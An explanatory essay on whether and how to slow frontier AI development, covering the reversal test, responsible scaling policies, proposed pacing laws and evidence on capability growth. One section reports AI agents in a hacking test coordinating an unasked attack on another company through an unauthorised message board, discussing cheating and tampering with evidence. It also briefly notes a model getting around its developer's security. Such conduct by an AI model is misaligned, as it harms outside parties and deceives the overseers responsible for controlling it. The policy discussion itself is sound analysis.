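People who defend human limits may simply prefer what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered them six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the one the other group had.

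Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. When someone thinks that raising a quantity such as human intelligence would be bad overall, they ask whether she thinks lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the current level is the best one, or at least that no small change could improve it. Since that is true of very few levels, she needs to explain why it is true of this one. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

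She may have a good explanation. For example, evolution may have found the best level, the change may be too costly or too risky, or it may do nothing for people who already exist. Bostrom and Ord consider these replies and reject them for medically safe ways to make people more intelligent.

When applied to the pace of AI, the test is hardest to pass for people who like the present pace. In an October poll, 27% of Americans said AI was developing at about the right speed. If they mean that both faster and slower would be worse, they need to explain why the present speed is best, since it results from investment, chip supplies and competition, and nobody chose it for humanity's benefit. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly passes the test immediately because she isn't defending the status quo.

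People who want to halt AI at today's level of capability, but wouldn't want to return to the models of 2020, need to explain why the best level is the one developers happened to reach in 2026. They can reasonably answer that people have survived today's models but might not survive much stronger ones, and that, unlike extinction, a halt can be reversed. Bostrom and Ord accept that risk can justify keeping things as they are if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. They also say that their reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, and superintelligence would be one.

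Bostrom and Ord add a second test, in which a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors make up for the loss with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Nobody would add new poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even if the poisoning had never happened.

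In a similar case for AI, suppose an earthquake destroys half of the world's advanced chip factories and sharply slows progress. Five years later, the owners are ready to reopen them. Someone who would have opposed an equal slowdown before the earthquake, but is now content with the slower pace or would even ban the reopening, may just favor whatever pace he is used to.

Both tests concern consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences, so the tests don't refute Sandel, who objects to an attitude rather than to its consequences.

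Sandel's critics can reply that the pursuit of progress is also valuable in itself. Joy quotes Oppenheimer, who said three months after the bombing of Hiroshima that knowledge and the power it gives are "of intrinsic value to humanity". *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply by a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, places Joy in a long line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who attacked the pursuit of knowledge. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The hominids could have foreseen few of the benefits, and certainly not literature or music.

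Joy agreed that knowledge is good but denied that it is worth a serious risk of extinction. This seems right, and the same applies to restraint. If discovery and restraint are both good in themselves, neither obviously outweighs a large number of lives.

### A safe and beneficial system

Suppose a new AI system would cure most childhood cancers, everyone has agreed to its launch, and people know for certain that it is safe and that nobody can misuse it. Most reasons for holding back then disappear. Gardiner's principle doesn't apply because there is no unacceptable worst case. The ability to stop is still worth keeping for the next system, but that is no reason to refuse this one.

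Someone with a standing commitment to restraint might worry that one exception will make the next one easier. She could avoid this by writing an exception into her rule from the start for any system known to be safe. In practice, the commitment is useful because developers never have that certainty and may be tempted to claim it.

Refusing to use the system wouldn't be more virtuous either. Someone who let a child die of leukaemia to practise self-control would show a lack of compassion. Humility might still affect how people use the system. For instance, they might keep training doctors to avoid depending on it completely.

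The worries of Jonas and Sandel are harder to dismiss. But a system that left people idle or took away their dignity wouldn't really be beneficial, so the objection to it would be an ordinary one about harm. To isolate the value of restraint itself, suppose people also keep their meaningful work and their sense that life is a gift. Then the only reason left to refuse the system is that refusing is good in itself, and it is hard to believe that this could justify a child's death. A believer who thinks God forbids such machines would still have a reason to refuse, but it wouldn't persuade parents who don't share his faith.

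Restraint is more plausibly good in itself when little is at stake. If the system did nothing more than make shopping slightly faster, people might well prefer to do without it. Joy quotes Henry David Thoreau, who measured people's wealth by how many things they could do without.

Some activities are also worth doing without help. A climber wants to reach the summit on foot, although a helicopter could take her there, and people still play chess decades after a computer beat the world champion. Refusing help is harder at work, because an accountant who does everything by hand will lose clients to one who uses AI. The profession could respond by reserving some tasks for people, which would limit how people use AI without limiting how capable it becomes.

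## The case for slowing down only as far as safety requires

Almost nobody would refuse a system known to be safe or launch one known to be deadly. People who take the middle position want AI development to continue, but only if each step waits for the safety work it needs.

### Responsible scaling policies

In a responsible scaling policy, a developer specifies in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the developer needs before going further. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that has promised not to train a more capable model without certain protections has a strong commercial reason to build them.

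Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, borrowing the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2024, explains that level 1 covers very basic systems such as chess programs, and that the safeguards get stricter as models become more capable. Under the 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could stay at level 2 while its abilities were well short of the thresholds. Beyond a threshold, it needed level 3 safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. In May 2025 the company applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

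Under these policies, crossing a threshold could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause, so companies had a reason not to declare that they had crossed one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had this incentive, which was one justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Competition was another justification. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

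So the policy now has two parts: the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic thinks that at certain thresholds every developer should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. It says it will promote these recommendations but that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026.

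Some people who had trusted the earlier policy felt betrayed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

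The complaint is fair, because a standing commitment protects against biased judgment only if the company can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic may also be right that pausing alone would do little good. If so, a binding rule has to come from a government or an agreement among several developers.

### A threshold in practice

One of Anthropic's current thresholds concerns AI's contribution to AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price. The second is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two.

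Suppose models would gain 10 points a year on some capability index without much help from AI. To meet the threshold in the second way, they would have to gain 20 points a year. Much of the increase would also have to be plausibly due to AI rather than extra staff or chips, and the trend would have to look likely to accelerate further. Using AI to double each researcher's productivity wouldn't be enough, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, so progress may speed up by much less.

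On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet it. The statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. Zinner sees good reason to rely on expectations, because developers have already done the research that sped up progress by the time benchmark scores show it, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. However, outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's judgment, because it has kept some of its forecasts private.

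Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by employees or models. It also plans more security research and more thorough alignment tests. Another goal was to become better at bypassing its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists that goal as completed in October, almost three months early.

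These consequences are much milder than a pause, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold met. The more a company loses by crossing a threshold, the less anyone should rely on the company to report it, so someone outside the company needs to judge whether it has crossed a threshold that can stop a training run.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Amodei thinks investing in safety is no longer enough. In his September essay he gave two reasons for also slowing the growth of capability. The first is that AI is doing more of the work of building AI, which he fears could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face in July.

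Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of copies of its agents on a test of hacking skills, and some of the problems had no legitimate solution. According to *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026), 1,196 agents that had started out working separately found the board, and more than 700 of them used it to discuss cheating. Agents also tampered with evidence of their actions. OpenAI repeatedly failed to notice that agents had been using the board since May, although the messages were on its own computers in something close to English.

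The agents were trying to score well on a test, not to overthrow humanity, but hundreds of them cooperated to attack another company without being asked. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this. There is much stronger evidence for his more modest claim that companies can lose track of what their agents are doing. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

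Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for how to use the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom argues for pausing late for the same reason, but Amodei thinks that time has already come.

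### From three steps to a law

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order.

The first measure is for every leading developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, examine the training process as well as finished models, and check whether the company keeps its promises. Other measures depend on this one, because a company is unlikely to slow down if it can't verify that its rivals are slowing down too.

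The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need the government's help. The third step is for democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance. China's foreign ministry responded by accusing American organisations of fearmongering.

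In June Amodei had already asked for government power to stop dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they release it.
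- Government testers or licensed third parties could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The last part is essentially a responsible scaling policy that a company can't rewrite.

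The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). During those days, the company can use the new model for safety and security work and keep using older models to improve capability.

Suppose a developer waits before using a new model to build its successor, and the previous model does the work in the meantime. The new model would need 120 days, and the previous one works half as fast. In a 14-day wait, the previous model does what the new one would have done in seven days, so the successor arrives only seven days late. A 90-day wait would delay it by 45 days. But if the new model would need only three days and the previous one 30, a 14-day wait would make the job take almost 16 days. So a short wait makes little difference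 to progress at an ordinary speed, but a large difference if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, which is when people would have the least time to react.

### What the companies have done

Anthropic has gone furthest in public. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Parekh reports that it is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic is burning part of its lead, using some of its time advantage over competitors to work on safety. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company hasn't promised to continue them. He considers a six-week delay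 substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman promised OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, just before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI delayed some training later that month after another model got around the company's security. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

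The other endorsements were vaguer. Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was correct but parts of the plan needed another look. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent evaluators but also wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster and warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities".

### Rules for stopping and for approving

Carlsmith prefers a standing system that can stop dangerous work and approve the next step once it is safe enough. A government could instead choose one long halt and decide later how to end it.

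A decades-long halt to AI development would probably break down. Many groups could build dangerous AI, a new government might withdraw from an agreement, and inspectors would struggle to detect research on better algorithms. If the halt might end early, people should use the time to learn as much as possible about making AI safe. Carlsmith thinks this requires research on actual AI systems, much of it done by AI, so the rules have to allow such work. He also expects companies and countries to be more willing to join a system that sets out how to get approval.

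*Coordinated Pausing* describes a simple scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers, once notified, pause related work. They analyse the problem, put precautions in place and resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds. In one variant, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

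A system for approving models is harder to get right than a ban. An inspector can check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Deciding whether a model is safe enough takes judgment, and a company with billions of dollars at stake will press for a favorable answer. Carlsmith accepts that a halt without an approval system might be worthwhile, at least at first, if further progress was extremely dangerous and anything else proved too complicated. But someone would still have to build that system before the halt could end safely.

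### Too little restraint, or too much

Advocates of a halt think companies' approach to pacing is far too weak. In November the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). They have a point, because Anthropic expects AI to double the pace of its research but may still start training its next model in January. Anthropic itself will decide whether its safety work is good enough by then.

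Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Advocates of a halt have little reason to be reassured, since they think companies will be the last to change their minds.

They also doubt that any test can tell a safe superintelligence from one that is pretending to be safe. If they are right, a strict rule against going ahead without evidence of safety would also stop development. The remaining disagreement is about when models become dangerous enough for the rule to apply, and who decides.

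Dave Karpf, who has written for years about technology executives' manifestos, objects to using evaluators inside AI companies as judges. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the law requires supervision and the government can impose huge fines. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers they sit beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001.

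Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf, because they would let government testers or licensed third parties block a model against the company's wishes. But these are only proposals, and voluntary testing has limits. In September, White reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, although the institute later tested an early version of Mythos 5.2.

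Other critics think pacing protects the companies that are already ahead. An agreement among competitors to slow down resembles a cartel, in which firms limit production to keep prices high. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*, the economist Luis Garicano made a related argument about an earlier Anthropic proposal, saying that leading companies worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because such models threaten their profits.

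The effect on competition depends on the rule. A limit on the most capable models restrains the leader first, because its rivals can keep improving until they reach the same limit. Expensive licences and tests favour large companies, which can afford them more easily than newcomers can. A ban on open-weight models would help the leaders most, but it isn't one of Amodei's five principles. Governments could supervise talks between companies so that the companies can agree on safety standards without agreeing on prices.

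Anthropic's commercial interests are a good reason to distrust its judgment about the details, but they don't show that it is exaggerating the danger of its products, since they also give it a reason to play that danger down. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the earlier proposal "cost-free" rhetoric and noted that it suited the company's plans to sell shares well. That criticism is harder to make now that Anthropic has delayed a model and reassigned 100 staff. Still, its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much.

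Many who favor speed also think the danger is exaggerated. Parekh recalls that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's first essay, and that Washington called it a hoax. Supporters of pacing can answer that the policy adjusts to the danger, so developers lose little time if tests show that their models are safe. This is only partly right, because a developer with a harmless model still has to wait if it can't show that the model is harmless.

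Even a short delay could matter if the benefits of superintelligence are as large as Bostrom supposes. About 7 million people die worldwide every six weeks. By Carlsmith's break-even test, a six-week delay to superintelligence would have to lower the risk of extinction by up to 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. If only Anthropic delayed, its rivals would keep working, so the delay would lead to far fewer deaths but also give the world less extra time to prepare.

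## How fast capability is growing, and what drives it

The effect of a six-week delay depends on how quickly models are improving. Benchmark scores and time horizons have risen faster since 2024, and OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss show a further speed-up in early 2026. Researchers disagree about the causes, which matter because some could continue for years while others would soon run out.

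### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers compute the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averaging over many tokens. The result is also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and one that gave each a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

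In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed that loss falls predictably as models grow. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found power laws, meaning that multiplying an input by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling a model's size multiplied its loss by about 0.95, as long as it had plenty of data. When compute was spent optimally, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the number of operations. Ten times the compute cut the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would have taken about a million times the compute.

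Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Given ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice until Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that it was wrong and that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's experiments had used the same schedule in every run for how much to adjust the weights at each step, which made training on small amounts of data look less effective than it was.

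DeepMind tested this conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The training used about as much compute as that of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, scoring more than seven percentage points higher on a broad multiple-choice exam.

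Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The first term, E = 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the added loss from limited model size. The third, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the added loss from limited training data.

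For Chinchilla the formula gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times the compute can make both the model and its dataset √10, or about 3.16, times larger. The loss is then

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86.

Another tenfold increase in compute would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss to 1.81. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.07 and the second by 0.05, although the second adds ten times as many operations. The formula gives 1.99 for Gopher, so Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data lowered the predicted loss by almost 0.06 with hardly any extra compute. That reduction is about four-fifths of what Chinchilla would gain from ten times as much compute.

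The exact constants in the fitted formula are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the formula was inconsistent with the two other methods in the original paper. Equal scaling works out at about 20 tokens per weight, which minimises the loss for a given training budget. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now often train a smaller model on far more text than this because it will be cheaper to run.

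### Why small falls in loss matter

Ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss that a better model could avoid. The total loss falls by less than 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86, because 1.69 of the original loss was unavoidable, leaving only 0.25 that a better model could remove.

Average loss also hides improvement on the tokens that matter most. Many tokens, such as the closing bracket in a line of code, are easy to predict, and only a few depend on difficult reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand is the key step in an argument, and a new model gives it a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 1%. The new model can follow arguments that the old one couldn't, but its average loss is lower by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045.

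Small improvements also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. Agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the difference, but the same effect helps explain why time horizons can grow so quickly.

OpenAI's researchers have relied on this for some time. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers, says the team behind GPT-4.5 thought of pretraining as compression. To predict text well, a model has to find structure in it, and the team expected even a small fall in loss to bring a large change in behaviour. But a scaling law predicts only the loss. When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

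### OpenAI's loss since 2022

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same collection of its own code, which it had kept out of training. These losses aren't comparable with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because they come from a different kind of text.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (about 50%).

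Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. Under the scaling laws, if compute and the quality of methods both grow by a constant factor each year, the loss should instead fall by a little less every year as it approaches the unavoidable minimum.

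One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 differed little in loss from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. The old rate of 0.022 a year therefore averages one large improvement, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with a long period in which pretraining hardly improved.

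The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this may account for the whole break. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, Brockman described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used the computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but considers it the one to accept unless a better one appears.

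If the loss had instead fallen steadily from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in late 2026, it would have fallen by about 0.04 a year, only twice the old rate. The timing of OpenAI's improvements could therefore account for much of the sevenfold difference, but it doesn't explain why the improvements became possible.

AI may also have helped make these advances. Pachocki thinks a surge of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, similar to the recent one in mathematics. The fall in loss should soon slow down if OpenAI was using up a backlog, but it could continue at this rate or get steeper if AI is producing a growing share of the new ideas.

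Some of the break may come from the measurement itself, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces fewer and longer tokens, each one is harder to predict. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later progress look more sudden. Because the test consists of code, a developer could also lower the loss by training on more code, without improving the model equally at everything else.

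Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, so better pretraining isn't unique to OpenAI. Data from other developers would help distinguish a general acceleration from one company's recovery.

### Capability indices

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason through intermediate steps doesn't lower its pretraining loss either.

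The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which comes from the research group Epoch AI. An index of this kind has to combine tests of very different difficulty. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing. The probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When a model's ability equals the difficulty, it has a 50% chance. A computer program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so researchers can compare models that didn't take exactly the same tests.

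The best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The scores have a margin of error of about three points, so small differences between models mean little.

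The size of a point also depends on how the researchers built the scale, so a steady rise of 14 points a year doesn't mean that each year's progress is equally useful or dangerous.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the acceleration was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, using only the data up to a certain date, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

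The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in training. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. But the fourth had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to detect a change.

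The ECI shows no sign of the sevenfold break in OpenAI's loss. The best score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 to February 2026, then by about 6 points over the next six months, or 13 a year. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning was already raising the index quickly while OpenAI's pretraining was not improving. Another is that these scores end in August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz describes the fall in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 as huge.

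### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret than an index score of 162, which doesn't show what a model can do. METR gives models a large set of tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks, or estimates how long they would need. It then fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate.

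In March 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers.

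A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, and the tasks are largely software problems with clear instructions, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for three working days. METR also tried tasks that need more judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters particularly for AI research, because a large part of it is choosing what to investigate, and nobody can check that choice automatically.

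The human times used for comparison are also uncertain. As of its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the error range was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much these problems matter. METR had treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact. Allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours.

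But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are too long by the same factor, their growth rate stays the same. An error that differs between short and long tasks would distort the growth rate. METR may, for instance, have used stronger people to time the harder tasks. They would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who timed the easier ones would have, so horizons would be growing faster than they seem to be. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. For now, the speed of growth is much better established than the length of any model's horizon.

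### Compute and better methods

A developer can improve a model by training it with more operations or by getting more from each operation. These gains multiply, so if training compute grows fourfold in a year and better methods make each operation six times as productive, the result is the same as using 24 times the compute with the old methods. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute.

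*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. If the compute used also grew fourfold a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, better methods would account for 56% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

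Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been the main driver of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Few people outside the companies could have supplied this evidence, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Those overestimates lead people to underestimate how much of a model's ability came from better methods.

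The two drivers are hard to separate completely, because some methods help more at a larger scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates what developers gained by switching from the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. The switch was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, from 2019, and four times the compute for PaLM, a Google model from 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a formula for the same gain, which is approximately a power law at large scale. An average such as sixfold a year may therefore overstate progress for small developers and understate it for the largest.

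Researchers also need compute to find better methods, since they have to test their ideas by training models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can therefore use chips to develop better algorithms even if it doesn't use them for a larger training run.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning became a major source of progress in late 2024. It probably explains much of the jump in the ECI, but Epoch AI can't isolate its effect, because developers increased its use within the same few months that they let models produce long chains of reasoning and use more compute per question.

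Part of this gain may be temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's training compute. The developer can increase it thirtyfold while raising total compute by only 29%. A further tenfold increase would triple the total. Once reinforcement learning accounts for most of the compute, it can't grow much faster than the supply of chips unless researchers find ways to make it more efficient.

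Different companies may also have gone through this change at different times, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. On this account, the 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, again by a factor of about two. If Anthropic's speed-up was a late version of OpenAI's, AI agents aren't needed to explain it, since they weren't good enough to explain the one in 2024. nostalgebraist also notes that growth in the industry's best scores hasn't sped up twice; each company sped up once, and Anthropic then moved into the lead.

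### AI doing AI research

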